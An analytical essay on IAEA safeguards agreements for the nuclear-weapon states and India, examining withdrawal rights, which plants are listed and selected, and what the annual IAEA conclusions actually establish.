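
The IAEA concluded that the material under safeguards in 2022 had stayed in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow. It also reported no withdrawals from the selected plants in France, Russia and Britain. It did not say this of China or the United States, which implies that at least one of them had withdrawn some material. The confidentiality clauses restrict what the IAEA may publish about such withdrawals.

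### France and its uranium suppliers

The French government explained its reasons for the agreement in the bill asking Parliament to approve it, the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France* (1980). Trade in nuclear material was growing, and exporting countries wanted to be sure that nobody would use their uranium or equipment to make bombs. Most demanded inspection only in countries without nuclear weapons, but some demanded it of every customer as a matter of principle. France had already accepted such conditions in several supply agreements and expected to accept more. Some of these agreements relied on Euratom's inspectors, but newer ones called for IAEA inspectors, who needed a legal basis for working in France.

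The French government assured Parliament that the agreement would not affect the weapons programme. France alone would decide whether to import material subject to IAEA inspection. It would remain free to use any material not covered by a peaceful-use commitment as it wished, including in weapons.

Article 1 of France's agreement covers only the nuclear material that France designates, in plants or parts of plants that it has listed. France can therefore list a plant and still keep some of the uranium inside it out of the agreement. Designated and undesignated uranium may pass through the same equipment, so Article 23 applies safeguards to the whole of any mixture for as long as it exists. When the operator separates the mixture, the accountants divide any losses and any newly produced material in proportion to how much of each kind went in.

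Suppose a plant uses 60 tonnes of designated uranium together with 40 tonnes of other uranium to produce 800 kg of plutonium. After separation, 480 kg stays under the agreement. France may use the other 320 kg, or 40 significant quantities, for any purpose. The British accountants at Sellafield divided plutonium between civil and military customers in much the same way.

France may also withdraw designated material after informing the IAEA and Euratom. If the uranium came from a supplier that insisted on peaceful use, withdrawing it for weapons would break France's promise to the supplier but not the safeguards agreement. The supplier could then refuse to sell France more uranium. For a country with a large nuclear industry, that is probably a more serious threat than a report to the Security Council, where France has a veto.

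### Euratom's inspectors in French plants

France's agreement with the IAEA covers much less than Euratom inspection does. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, France told the other members of the NPT that all its facilities holding civil nuclear material are subject to Euratom inspection. Since Britain left Euratom, France has been the only nuclear-weapon state with outside inspectors responsible for its whole civil industry. In 1967 Roberto Gaja feared that French companies would escape Euratom's controls, but they did not.

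Euratom receives the accounts from French operators and sends reports to the IAEA. The IAEA checks Euratom's findings at the plants it has selected and can make its own measurements there. It must consider how effective Euratom is when deciding how much to inspect a plant, so good work by Euratom reduces the number of IAEA visits. France must approve the detailed rules for each plant before they take effect.

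Unlike the IAEA, Euratom can also penalise a company that breaks the rules, since its safeguards include a system of sanctions, as the preamble notes. The IAEA deals with governments. Its Board can call on France or Euratom to correct a problem and, if they don't, can report the case to the Security Council or take the other measures in the IAEA's Statute.

Euratom's task is to ensure that civil material is used as intended, and the Euratom treaty exempts material meant for defence. Its inspectors can confirm that a company put its plutonium into reactor fuel as declared. They have no access to the plutonium in the weapons programme, so even inspecting every civil plant would not reveal the size of the military stock.

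The three French plants under IAEA safeguards in 2022 handle the most sensitive material in the civil industry. They are the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the plant at Marcoule that mixes plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel, and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Tricastin. The IAEA had selected none of France's more than 50 power reactors. The choice of plants is close to how the IAEA sets priorities in non-nuclear-weapon states. It is also useful to foreign customers, since La Hague has reprocessed fuel from Germany, Japan and other countries.

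La Hague is also one of the hardest plants to inspect. In a typical year it processes about 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel containing roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium. A 0.5 per cent error in measuring that plutonium would amount to 50 kg, or about six significant quantities. Inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras and instruments inside the plant as well as on its accounts.

### The Soviet offer of 1985

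In the 1960s, the Soviet Union refused to allow any inspectors on its territory. In 1985 it agreed to admit them as "an act of good will", according to the preamble in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). It said it wanted to encourage more countries to join the NPT and accept safeguards, and to help develop the safeguards themselves. None of its stated reasons involved foreign suppliers.

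The Soviet Union made a small offer, which the preamble limits to "some" peaceful facilities, "namely several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors". The preamble does not mention the enrichment and reprocessing plants, where a state could most quickly turn civil material into weapons material. Both the Soviet Union and the United States could add or remove facilities freely, but the American list starts from every facility without direct national security significance, while the Soviet Union had to list only the plants it chose to offer.

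Article 2 of the Soviet agreement gives the IAEA the right, but not the obligation, to apply safeguards at the plants on the list, so the IAEA can leave a selected plant uninspected without breaking the agreement. The French and British agreements also oblige the IAEA to apply safeguards at the plants it has selected. The state reports only on the selected plants, so the IAEA receives no accounts for the rest of the civil industry, including listed plants it has not selected.

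Withdrawal works much as it does under the American agreement. The state notifies the IAEA of the plant, the date, and the quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards on that material then end.

Inspecting a few reactors could reveal very little about the Soviet nuclear industry, but it had some technical value. Under Article 3, the IAEA is to be guided by the aim of improving safeguards techniques. The Soviet Union had sold power reactors of its own design to Finland and to its allies in Eastern Europe, where inspection was compulsory, so inspectors could try out methods at similar reactors in the Soviet Union.

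Russia took over the agreement when the Soviet Union broke up. The IAEA published Russia's Additional Protocol in January 2008 as an addendum to the Soviet text. Unlike the IAEA's model text, the protocol does not provide for complementary access, which means short-notice visits beyond the declared plants.

### The fuel reserve at Angarsk

The one Russian facility under safeguards in 2022 was a store, and it almost certainly belongs to the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the centre in 2007, and Armenia and Ukraine joined later. It aims to give countries a reliable supply of reactor fuel so that they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants. A member country owns a share in the centre and can buy enrichment services but has no access to the centrifuge technology.

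The centre also holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries outside the partnership. Under an agreement that Russia and the IAEA signed in March 2010, Russia set aside 120 tonnes, enough for about two full cores of a large power reactor. A country with safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities can ask the IAEA for some of this uranium if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. If the IAEA's Director General approves the request, Russia sells the uranium at the market price.

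Inspection is valuable here because a foreign government that gives up its plans for an enrichment plant and relies on the reserve needs to know that the uranium exists and that Russia has not secretly sold it. Inspectors can check this by weighing the cylinders, measuring the enrichment of the uranium inside and sealing them. They can also verify a cylinder before it leaves Russia, which makes it easier for inspectors to take over in the country that receives it.

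Russia can remove the store from its list under the 1985 agreement, and it can withdraw the uranium by giving notice. Doing so would break the separate agreement on the reserve, which requires Russia to keep the uranium available, and would ruin the centre's reputation with its customers. The reserve agreement and the centre's reputation give the IAEA better grounds than the safeguards agreement does for expecting the uranium to be there next year.

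If the reserve averages 4 per cent enrichment, it contains 4.8 tonnes of uranium-235, or 64 significant quantities. That is a lot of material, but it is already enriched and stored in cylinders, and the IAEA does not inspect the plant that enriched it. Russia has four large enrichment plants, including one at Angarsk next to the store, and the IAEA had none of them under safeguards in 2022. An inspector at the store can confirm that all the cylinders are in place but cannot tell what else Russia is enriching at the Angarsk plant.

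### China's agreement and its list

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and announced at the agency's General Conference in September 1985 that it would open some civilian plants to inspection. China and the IAEA signed an agreement three years later. China did not yet belong to the NPT, so the agreement's preamble does not mention the treaty. According to the preamble in the IAEA's French text, *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China made the offer to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to support the aims of the IAEA's Statute.

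The preamble also suggests that China had a practical reason for the agreement, which was trade. It records China's declarations that countries buying its nuclear goods must accept IAEA safeguards and that China would use nuclear goods bought abroad only for peaceful purposes. China was beginning to build nuclear power stations and wanted foreign technology, and the agreement gave suppliers a way to check on what they sold.

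Most of the Chinese agreement closely follows the Soviet one. China chooses some of its civil plants for safeguards, changes the list as it sees fit and withdraws material by giving notice. But the Soviet and American agreements both require inspectors to use the same procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states, and the Chinese agreement leaves this out. It requires only that inspectors follow the procedures in the agreement. Those are much the same in practice, so China probably left the requirement out because it was not trying to show foreign competitors that its industry carried an equal burden.

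China's agreement covers only "certain" facilities. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' wording suggests that all civilian ones are included: its account of China's non-proliferation policy says that China volunteered "its civilian nuclear facilities" for safeguards in 1985.

China's list has nevertheless grown from nine facilities in 2004 to 30 now, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's national report to the NPT's review conference. The 30 include pressurised-water reactors (the most common type of power reactor), a heavy-water reactor, research reactors, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, an enrichment plant and a production line for nuclear fuel. China had 59 power units in operation at the end of 2025, so unless some entries cover several units, many of its power reactors must be missing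 from the list.

The IAEA had only two of the listed facilities under safeguards in 2022. One was a power reactor, probably the gas-cooled one at Shidao Bay in Shandong province. The national report says that the IAEA selected this reactor and worked with China on a method for inspecting it. Its unusual design makes it more useful to the IAEA than another ordinary power station would be. In most reactors the fuel is in large assemblies with serial numbers that inspectors can count. At Shidao Bay it is in hundreds of thousands of balls, each the size of a tennis ball, which move continuously through the reactor.

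Each fuel ball contains about 7 grams of uranium enriched to about 8.5 per cent, or roughly 0.6 grams of uranium-235, so it would take about 126,000 fresh balls to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors need a reliable way to count balls in bulk and to check that used ones go into the store, but they don't need to find every missing ball. If other countries buy reactors of this kind, the IAEA can inspect them with a method it has already tried.

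China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in March 2002, according to its national report. But like Russia's, its protocol does not provide for complementary access. It mainly requires China to supply information.

### Russian centrifuges in China

The enrichment plant on China's list is near Hanzhong in Shaanxi province. In the early 1990s Russia agreed to supply the centrifuges for it, on condition that China used them only for peaceful purposes and let the IAEA inspect the plant. Russia, China and the IAEA then worked out how inspectors could check the plant without learning the design of the Russian machines. The Hexapartite project had tackled the same problem for Western centrifuges ten years earlier.

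Under Article 22 of its 1988 agreement, China can ask the IAEA to safeguard certain nuclear material if it has promised another country that the material will be under safeguards. The IAEA may apply the safeguards either to that material or to an equivalent amount of the same composition. For example, if China imports 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, it can keep its promise by placing 100 tonnes of its own uranium, enriched to the same level, under safeguards. The exporter can be confident that this much uranium is under inspection in China, but not that it is the uranium it sold. If the agreement ends, China can ask the IAEA to continue these safeguards.

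Article 22 deals with nuclear material and does not mention equipment, so China had to put the whole plant on the list to cover the centrifuges. Article 34 allows China to take the plant off again. Russia could object if it did, because China would be breaking the terms of the sale, but the IAEA could not. The inspections at Hanzhong therefore depend on Russia continuing to insist on the condition it set thirty years ago. The French agreement works similarly, with uranium suppliers in Russia's place, but France has many suppliers and would have to satisfy all of them.

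The condition also applies only to what Russia sold. China has since developed its own centrifuges and installed them in new plants, where no foreign government has any say. The national report mentions only one enrichment plant on the list, although China also enriches uranium at Lanzhou and in Sichuan province. The share of China's enrichment industry open to inspectors has shrunk as China has expanded it with its own machines, because a supplier has leverage only while the customer can't make the product itself.

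### Fast reactors and civil plutonium

The Chinese plants that worry other governments most are probably not on the list. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) describes a "rapid nuclear buildup" in China. More warheads may require more plutonium, and outside analysts have asked whether some of it could come from civil plants.

Their main concern is a pair of CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu in Fujian province. A fast reactor, unlike an ordinary one, does not slow down the neutrons that sustain its chain reaction. Its operator can surround the core with a blanket of uranium-238, which captures stray neutrons and turns into plutonium. If the operator removes the blanket fairly early, it contains very pure plutonium-239, which weapon designers prefer. China is also building reprocessing plants in Gansu province that could separate this plutonium. Every 100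 kg of it would be more than 12 significant quantities.

The US Defense Department has argued in its annual reports on the Chinese military that these reactors and reprocessing plants could supply plutonium for new warheads. China describes them as part of its civil energy programme, which is reasonable because a country with limited uranium can use the plutonium from a blanket to fuel more reactors. Japan, France and India have all built fast reactors with this aim. The same equipment can serve either purpose, as it did at Calder Hall, so photographs of the buildings cannot show which one China intends.

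Inspection could settle part of the question. If the IAEA measured the plutonium as it left the reprocessing plants and kept it under seal, other governments would learn whether it had stayed in the civil programme. But the Chinese ministry does not include fast reactors or reprocessing plants among the types of facility it has submitted. The report's description of China's advanced reactors covers the gas-cooled reactor, a small modular reactor and fusion research, but not the fast reactors. In 2022 the IAEA had no Chinese fast reactor or reprocessing plant under safeguards.

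Listing them would not prevent military use, because China could withdraw the plutonium after giving notice. But it would make secret military use harder, because China would have to either notify the IAEA and state the quantity or hide the removal from inspectors who had measured the stock.

For about twenty years other governments had a less reliable source of information. In 1997 nine countries, including the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed on guidelines for managing civil plutonium. Each sends the IAEA a yearly statement of its holdings, which the IAEA publishes without checking. China's last statement reported 40.9 kg of separated plutonium at the end of 2016, about five significant quantities. By early 2025 it had published no further figures. Construction of the first CFR-600 began in December 2017, so China stopped reporting at about the time its civil plutonium programme became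 large enough to matter.

China's general position, set out in the national report, is that transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and that disclosing sensitive information can itself harm non-proliferation and strategic stability. This argument is about nuclear weapons and is harder to apply to a stock of reactor fuel. But Britain once kept its reactor-grade plutonium figures secret because they would have helped foreign analysts estimate its weapons stock. China may have the same reason for secrecy, particularly if its civil and military programmes share plants or staff. It may also want to keep the option of using the plutonium for civil or military purposes.

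## India's division of its reactors into civilian and military

India has nuclear weapons but does not belong to the NPT. The treaty would admit it only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, because India exploded its first device in 1974, after the cut-off date. Its plutonium came from Cirus, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada then ended its cooperation, and the United States led other exporters in forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports (The Federal, *India's PFBR reaches criticality*). For about thirty years India could buy very little nuclear fuel or technology abroad.

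India built its own power reactors, mostly on the Canadian design, but could not mine enough uranium to run them. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues estimated in *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (2006) that the country needed about 475 tonnes a year for electricity and weapons together and mined less than 300. It made up the difference from an old stockpile, which they expected to run out by 2007. "The truth is we were desperate," an unnamed Indian official told the BBC, according to Foreign Policy In Focus.

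### The bargain of 2005–2008

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal under which Bush would ask Congress to change American law and the suppliers' group to make an exception for India. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol.

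American law and international practice at the time required comprehensive safeguards in any country that wanted to buy nuclear technology. The Congressional Research Service (2006) wrote that the administration appeared to be asking for acceptance of "a lower level of assurance". In December 2006, Congress allowed the president to waive the legal requirements. The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement in August 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also waived its requirement, after what a critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls "much arm-twisting" by Washington. The US-India cooperation agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

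India had to separate the civilian and military parts of a single nuclear programme. Its weapons work was an offshoot of its power research and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme", as the Ministry of External Affairs (2006) put it in the separation plan. To classify each facility, officials considered what it did, where it was and whether its material mattered to national security. The ministry called the division "solely an Indian determination".

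The plan opened 14 of 22 power reactors to inspection, in stages up to 2014. Varadarajan's *Nuclear separation plan* (2006) lists them, and Mian and colleagues give their capacities:

| Group | Reactors | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Under inspection already, or bought from Russia on that condition | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 2,620 MW |
| Newly offered | Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 1,760 MW |
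| Kept outside | Madras 1–2, Tarapur 3–4, Kaiga 1–4 | 2,350 MW |

Oneindia's *14 thermal reactors to be put under IAEA guards* (2006) reported the government's claim that the plan would raise the share of capacity under safeguards from 19 to 65 per cent. Much of that increase would have happened anyway, because the two large Russian reactors were sold on condition that they be inspected. Without the eight newly offered reactors, 39 per cent of the capacity of the same 22 reactors would have been under safeguards.

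India also offered some fuel and heavy-water plants and promised to close Cirus in 2010. It kept its enrichment and reprocessing plants off the list, along with Dhruva (its other reactor for weapons plutonium) and the whole fast breeder programme. It would decide for itself whether any future reactor was civilian. The Congressional Research Service reported that American experts thought the types of facility under inspection mattered as well as the number. The plan was weak by that test because it left out enrichment and reprocessing.

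### A stricter rule on leaving safeguards

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) is item-specific and leaves India free to choose what it offers. The annexed list was blank at signing. But once it lists a facility, India has much less freedom than the five nuclear-weapon states, which can withdraw material by giving notice.

The agreement's stated aim is to guard against the withdrawal of material from civilian use "at any time". A facility comes off the list only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The agreement has no exit clause like those in the American and British agreements. It lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both sides agree to terminate it.

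Nuclear material can leave safeguards if India returns it to the supplier, uses it up, or replaces it. In the earlier example, the United States could lawfully move 10 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium to an unlisted plant. To do the same, India would first need the IAEA's agreement, and would have to place under safeguards other uranium with at least as much uranium-235, at a similar or higher enrichment, so the amount under inspection would not shrink. Small exemptions exist, including one for up to a kilogram of plutonium.

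Safeguards also apply to plants that India has kept off the list while they handle safeguarded material. If fuel from a listed reactor is going to an unlisted reprocessing plant, for example, the IAEA must confirm its inspection arrangements before the fuel moves. The IAEA undertakes to apply safeguards to everything India has submitted, whereas in the United States it picks a few plants from a long list. A typical 220 MW Indian reactor makes about 120 kg of plutonium a year, which is enough under the agreement to give inspectors a right of access at all times.

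Critics of the deal focused on a sentence in the preamble stating that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted. The agreement does not define these measures, and the critics feared that India would claim a right to take reactors out of safeguards if, for example, suppliers cut off its fuel after another nuclear test. The preamble gives this fear some support by calling access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" of India's consent to inspection.

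The operative clauses, however, do not let India remove a working reactor from safeguards on its own, and a preamble normally helps to interpret such clauses without overriding them. India could also keep its reactors running by less drastic means, such as drawing on a fuel reserve or loading Indian uranium, which would then come under safeguards. The IAEA has the better legal case, but a future Indian government could use the preamble's wording as an argument in a crisis.

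### How imported fuel can free uranium for weapons

A more serious objection applies even if India keeps every promise in the agreement. Before the deal, nearly all its reactors drew on the same scarce domestic uranium. If the civilian reactors run on imported fuel, Indian mines have to supply only the rest. K. Subrahmanyam, a prominent Indian strategist, argued in the Times of India in December 2005 that India should declare as many power reactors civilian as it could, run them on imported fuel, and save its own uranium for making weapons-grade plutonium.

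Mian and colleagues worked out how much uranium this could free. The table combines their estimates for the situation after 2014, with reactors running at 80 per cent of capacity:

| Natural uranium needed from Indian mines each year | Without imports | With imports |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water reactors under safeguards | 300 t | 0 t |
| Eight power reactors kept outside | 338 t | 338 t |
| Weapons reactors and enrichment | 45 t | 45 t |
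| Total | 683 t | 383 t |

They expected new mines to raise production to between 450 and 500 tonnes. India would still have been about 180 to 230 tonnes short without imports, but would have 70 to 120 tonnes to spare with them.

Current official estimates support the figures for the eight reactors. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute, quotes the Department of Atomic Energy's estimates of the fuel that each size of reactor needs. Converted from uranium dioxide to uranium and reduced to 80 per cent operation, these estimates give about 330 tonnes of uranium a year.

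India could turn the spare uranium into weapons material by removing the fuel from one of the eight reactors early, as the operators at Calder Hall could. Fuel normally stays in until each tonne has produced about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat. If the operator removes it after 1,000, the plutonium is nearly 95 per cent plutonium-239, and each tonne of fuel yields about 0.9 kg of it:

70 t × 0.9 kg = 63 kg

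120 t × 0.9 kg = 108 kg

Mian and colleagues round this to between 60 and 100 kg a year, enough for 12 to 20 warheads at their figure of 5 kg each. Cirus and Dhruva together were making enough for about six.

Running a whole 220 MW reactor this way would produce about 200 kg a year but would be difficult. The reactor would use 222 tonnes of uranium instead of 32, and the refuelling machine would have to work seven times as fast. A normal day's refuelling takes two or three hours, so the machine would run for 14 to 21 hours a day. The spent fuel would also take up nearly 90 per cent of the reprocessing capacity India had in 2006.

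None of this would break the safeguards agreement. Inspectors at Narora could account for every imported fuel bundle while Indian uranium that once would have gone to Narora was used in a reactor at Kalpakkam to make plutonium for warheads. The inspections would be reliable, but the deal that brought the inspectors there would still have increased India's capacity to make weapons.

The separation plan also reduced the supply of new plutonium available for weapons. A country with India's experience can make bombs even from the less pure plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. Mian and colleagues calculated that opening the eight reactors to inspection would cut India's yearly output of such plutonium outside safeguards from about 2,200 to 1,250 kg. But the plan would not cover the 11.5 tonnes already produced outside inspection, or the 4.3 tonnes that reactors still awaiting safeguards would add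 by 2014.

### The reply to the critics

India's government never committed to limiting its weapons material, so it had little need to rebut the argument. Anil Kakodkar, who ran the Department of Atomic Energy, said in February 2006 that the breeder programme had to stay off the civilian list both for energy security and to maintain the nuclear deterrent. He also said safeguards would hamper research on breeders. Mian and colleagues answered that inspections did not seem to have held back the German and Japanese programmes.

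Ashley Tellis, who had advised the State Department on the deal, argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India did not need imports to build a much larger arsenal. He considered a case in which India used a quarter of the core in each of its eight unsafeguarded reactors to make weapons plutonium. These reactors and the two weapons reactors would need between 20,903 and 30,212 tonnes of uranium over the rest of their lives. Nearly all of this would go to the eight reactors, and he judged their share to be well within India's reasonably assured reserves. The eight reactors alone would make enough plutonium for more than 2,000 warheads. If India could have done this all along and had not, its arsenal was not limited by a lack of uranium.

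Tellis counted uranium in the ground, whereas Mian and colleagues counted what India could mine and mill each year. They can both be right, because India had enough ore for a large arsenal but in 2006 could not mine it fast enough to both run its power stations and expand weapons production. Local opposition was delaying new mines. Imports therefore spared India a choice between electricity and warheads that it would otherwise have faced for some years, though this mattered less as its mines expanded.

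### What has happened since

Later estimates do not suggest that India used its power reactors for weapons on a large scale. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) judged that, at the end of 2014, the plutonium in Indian weapons came mainly from small dedicated reactors and partly from power reactors. These are outside estimates, because India does not publish its stocks. They cannot show where the spare uranium went, or how many warheads India would have made without the deal.

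Some of this uranium may be going to enrichment. An investigation by the Center for Public Integrity (2015) described a secret 2012 letter in which the environment ministry approved new construction at a military centrifuge site near Mysore. The plan was to feed the centrifuges with uranium from Indian mines. Making a kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes about 220 kg of natural uranium if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, so 70 to 120 tonnes could yield roughly 320 to 550 kg. In 2006 India's centrifuges could produce only about 20 kg a year. The institute thought that most of India's highly enriched uranium was for submarine reactors, which are also outside safeguards.

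The civilian side has grown. India began adding facilities to the blank list in 2009, and the IAEA published another addition in January 2020, in a circular also titled *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020). Rajasthan 8 started its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026) reports that the state operator will have 25 reactors with a total capacity of 9,480 MW once the reactor enters service.

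Of those 25, probably 17 are under safeguards. Thirteen are from the original plan, not counting the long-closed Rajasthan 1, and the other four are the large reactors that India has since built at Kakrapar and Rajasthan. This count assumes that India has listed all four for safeguards. If so, about three-quarters of the operator's capacity is open to inspection, a larger share than the plan promised. The share has risen because India built new civilian reactors. The same eight reactors remain outside safeguards, so the military side has lost no capacity.

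Mian and colleagues considered the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam the most important potential source of new weapons plutonium, and they assumed that it would be finished in 2010. It first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Kalpakkam reactor milestone a leg-up to India's energy security*, and had yet to operate at full power, as Sharma noted in *India's fast breeder reactor attains criticality*. Because of the delay, it did not produce the roughly two tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium that it could have made in the meantime.

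At 80 per cent of full power, the breeder reactor could produce about 135 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, or 17 significant quantities, in the uranium blanket around its core. In a July 2006 draft, *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal*, Mian and colleagues counted this plutonium among the effects of the deal. They wrote that India could go from producing about seven warheads' worth of plutonium a year to between 40 and 50, with the breeder accounting for more than half of the increase. In their published article, they concede that India would have kept the breeder outside safeguards even without the deal, and they attribute to the deal only the plutonium that imported fuel makes possible.

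India describes the breeder as a step towards reactors that run on thorium, which it has plenty of. No inspector will be able to tell other governments whether the plutonium bred in its blanket goes to that programme or to warheads. The first core is designed to hold 1.9 tonnes of plutonium, nearly 240 significant quantities, from the stock India has kept outside safeguards.

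## What the agreements share and whether they are hollow

The five voluntary offer agreements and India's agreement differ mainly in how much the state can hold back and how easily it can take material out again. The numbers of plants come from the IAEA's list for 2022, which Hiroshima for Global Peace summarises:

| | Who lists the plants | Who selects from the list | How material leaves | Plants under safeguards, 2022 | What the public can read |
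|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The state: all plants without "direct national security significance" | IAEA | By notice | 1 | The list of eligible licensed plants |
| United Kingdom | The state: all plants except those it excludes for national security | IAEA | By notice, for national security reasons | 3 | Yearly figures for withdrawals and inspections |
| France | The state: plants it chooses, and the material in them that it designates | IAEA | By notice | 3 | Yearly civil plutonium holdings |
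| Russia | The state: some civil plants | IAEA | By notice | 1 | Yearly civil plutonium holdings |
| China | The state: some civil plants | IAEA | By notice | 2 | Number and types of listed plants; no plutonium figures after 2016 |
| India | The state: plants it calls civilian | Nobody; the IAEA must cover them all | If India replaces it, uses it up or returns it to the supplier | 16 | The list of plants |

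The five nuclear-weapon states together had ten plants under safeguards, compared with nine in Pakistan and 16 in India. India's plants included 11 power reactors, and possibly more, since some entries probably cover two units.

The total for the five has barely changed. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports ten selected plants, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, reports ten again for 2024. Britain's regulator counted four British plants in 2025, one more than in 2022, so the total may have risen slightly since.

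### What the IAEA concludes each year

The IAEA's annual Safeguards Statement gives its conclusions for each type of agreement. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that nuclear material in the selected plants of the five states had stayed in peaceful activities "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". El Balad reports that it reached the same conclusion for 2025.

The second half of that sentence greatly weakens the first, because the sentence would still be true if a state gave notice and emptied every selected plant. Readers can tell that no one broke the agreement, but not whether the material is still there.

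The IAEA does add some detail in the background to its statement. For 2023, as for 2022, it reported no withdrawals from the selected plants in France, Russia and Britain, and did not say the same of China and the United States. (Britain's small yearly withdrawals presumably come from listed plants that the IAEA has not selected.)

The IAEA has also changed how it describes the evidence behind the conclusion. It reported no indication of "diversion" of the material in its statement for 2018, but by the statement for 2020 it was reporting no indication of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards". The new wording is more accurate, because a nuclear-weapon state that gives notice and sends uranium to a bomb factory has not diverted it under its agreement. The Japanese summary for 2024 still uses the word for diversion, so a reader could easily conclude that the IAEA had ruled out military use.

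For a state with a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA looks for evidence of three things:

- removal of declared material from peaceful use
- undeclared production or processing at declared plants
- undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country

IAEA analysts compare a state's reports with inspection results, published sources and information from third parties, and they have to resolve any inconsistencies. If they finish this work and find nothing of concern, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful activities.

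The published yearly finding for the five nuclear-weapon states covers only material already under safeguards. In Germany or the Netherlands, the finding would also cover an operator secretly feeding undeclared uranium into a centrifuge plant. At a selected plant in Britain or China, inspectors may well look for this, but the finding does not rule it out.

The IAEA makes a stronger claim about an inspected Indian power reactor than about the French reprocessing plant at La Hague. In India it checks for misuse of the listed plants as well as diversion of the material, and it concluded for 2023 that everything under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concluded only that the material stayed in peaceful activities or was withdrawn from safeguards.

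Even if the five opened every civil plant, they could not earn the broader conclusion, because some of their nuclear material is in warheads.

The compulsory system has limits too. "No indication" means the IAEA looked and found no evidence, and its chance of finding any depends on its access. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that a country without an Additional Protocol has no undeclared material or activities. Forty-five states were in that position in 2023.

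### How much a clean report should change a suspicion

A report is evidence only to the extent that the inspectors would probably have written a different one if the suspicion were true. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a nuclear-weapon state is enlarging its arsenal. The IAEA then issues a clean report on the state's selected civil plants. If the state makes its new weapons material at military sites, the inspectors will find the same thing at the civil plants whether or not the arsenal is growing. Say a clean report is 99 per cent likely in both cases, with the remaining 1 per cent for false alarms. The chance that the arsenal is growing, given the clean report, is:

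0.5 × 0.99 ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 50 per cent

The suspicion has not moved, and twenty more years of clean reports from the same plants would not move it either.

Now suppose the government has a different worry, that the state is secretly removing plutonium from a selected store. Inspectors count the containers there and check the seals. A clean report is still 99 per cent likely if no plutonium has gone, but only 30 per cent likely if some has, because inspectors would usually notice:

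0.5 × 0.30 ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 23 per cent

The same inspectors doing the same work have more than halved this suspicion.

The right to withdraw material makes the report less useful again. Suppose the government cares about any military use of the stored plutonium, open or secret, and thinks that a state wanting it for weapons would be equally likely to give notice or to remove it secretly. If the state gives notice, the report is still clean 99 per cent of the time. The chance of a clean report, if the state is taking plutonium for weapons, is then the average of 99 and 30 per cent, or 64.5 per cent:

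0.5 × 0.645 ÷ (0.5 × 0.645 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 39 per cent

The extra sentence that the IAEA publishes about France, Russia and Britain, which costs nothing to print, undoes most of this damage. If the IAEA reports that the state made no withdrawals, the government can rule out an open withdrawal. Its suspicion then falls to about 13 per cent, provided that a state with no military plans for the plutonium would have left it in place. For China and the United States, its suspicion would stay at 39 per cent. All these percentages are invented, but the ranking would be the same with any reasonable figures.

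A government can also learn something from which plants a state chooses to list. Suppose 80 per cent of states with purely civil plans for a reprocessing plant would list it, compared with 40 per cent of those that wanted some of the plutonium for weapons. If a government thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a state wanted plutonium for weapons, a refusal to list the plant would raise that estimate to 75 per cent. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because states have other reasons for refusing. Britain, for example, excluded plutonium that it never needed for weapons because it wanted to hide the size of its military stock.

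### The right to take material out

Llew Smith, who spent years questioning British ministers about withdrawals, wanted the government to give up the right to make them. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the Trilateral Initiative, thought verifying disarmament required agreements that states could not leave at will.

Governments reply that they never offered what these critics want. John Moore said so in 1983, as does the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation in its history of the American agreement.

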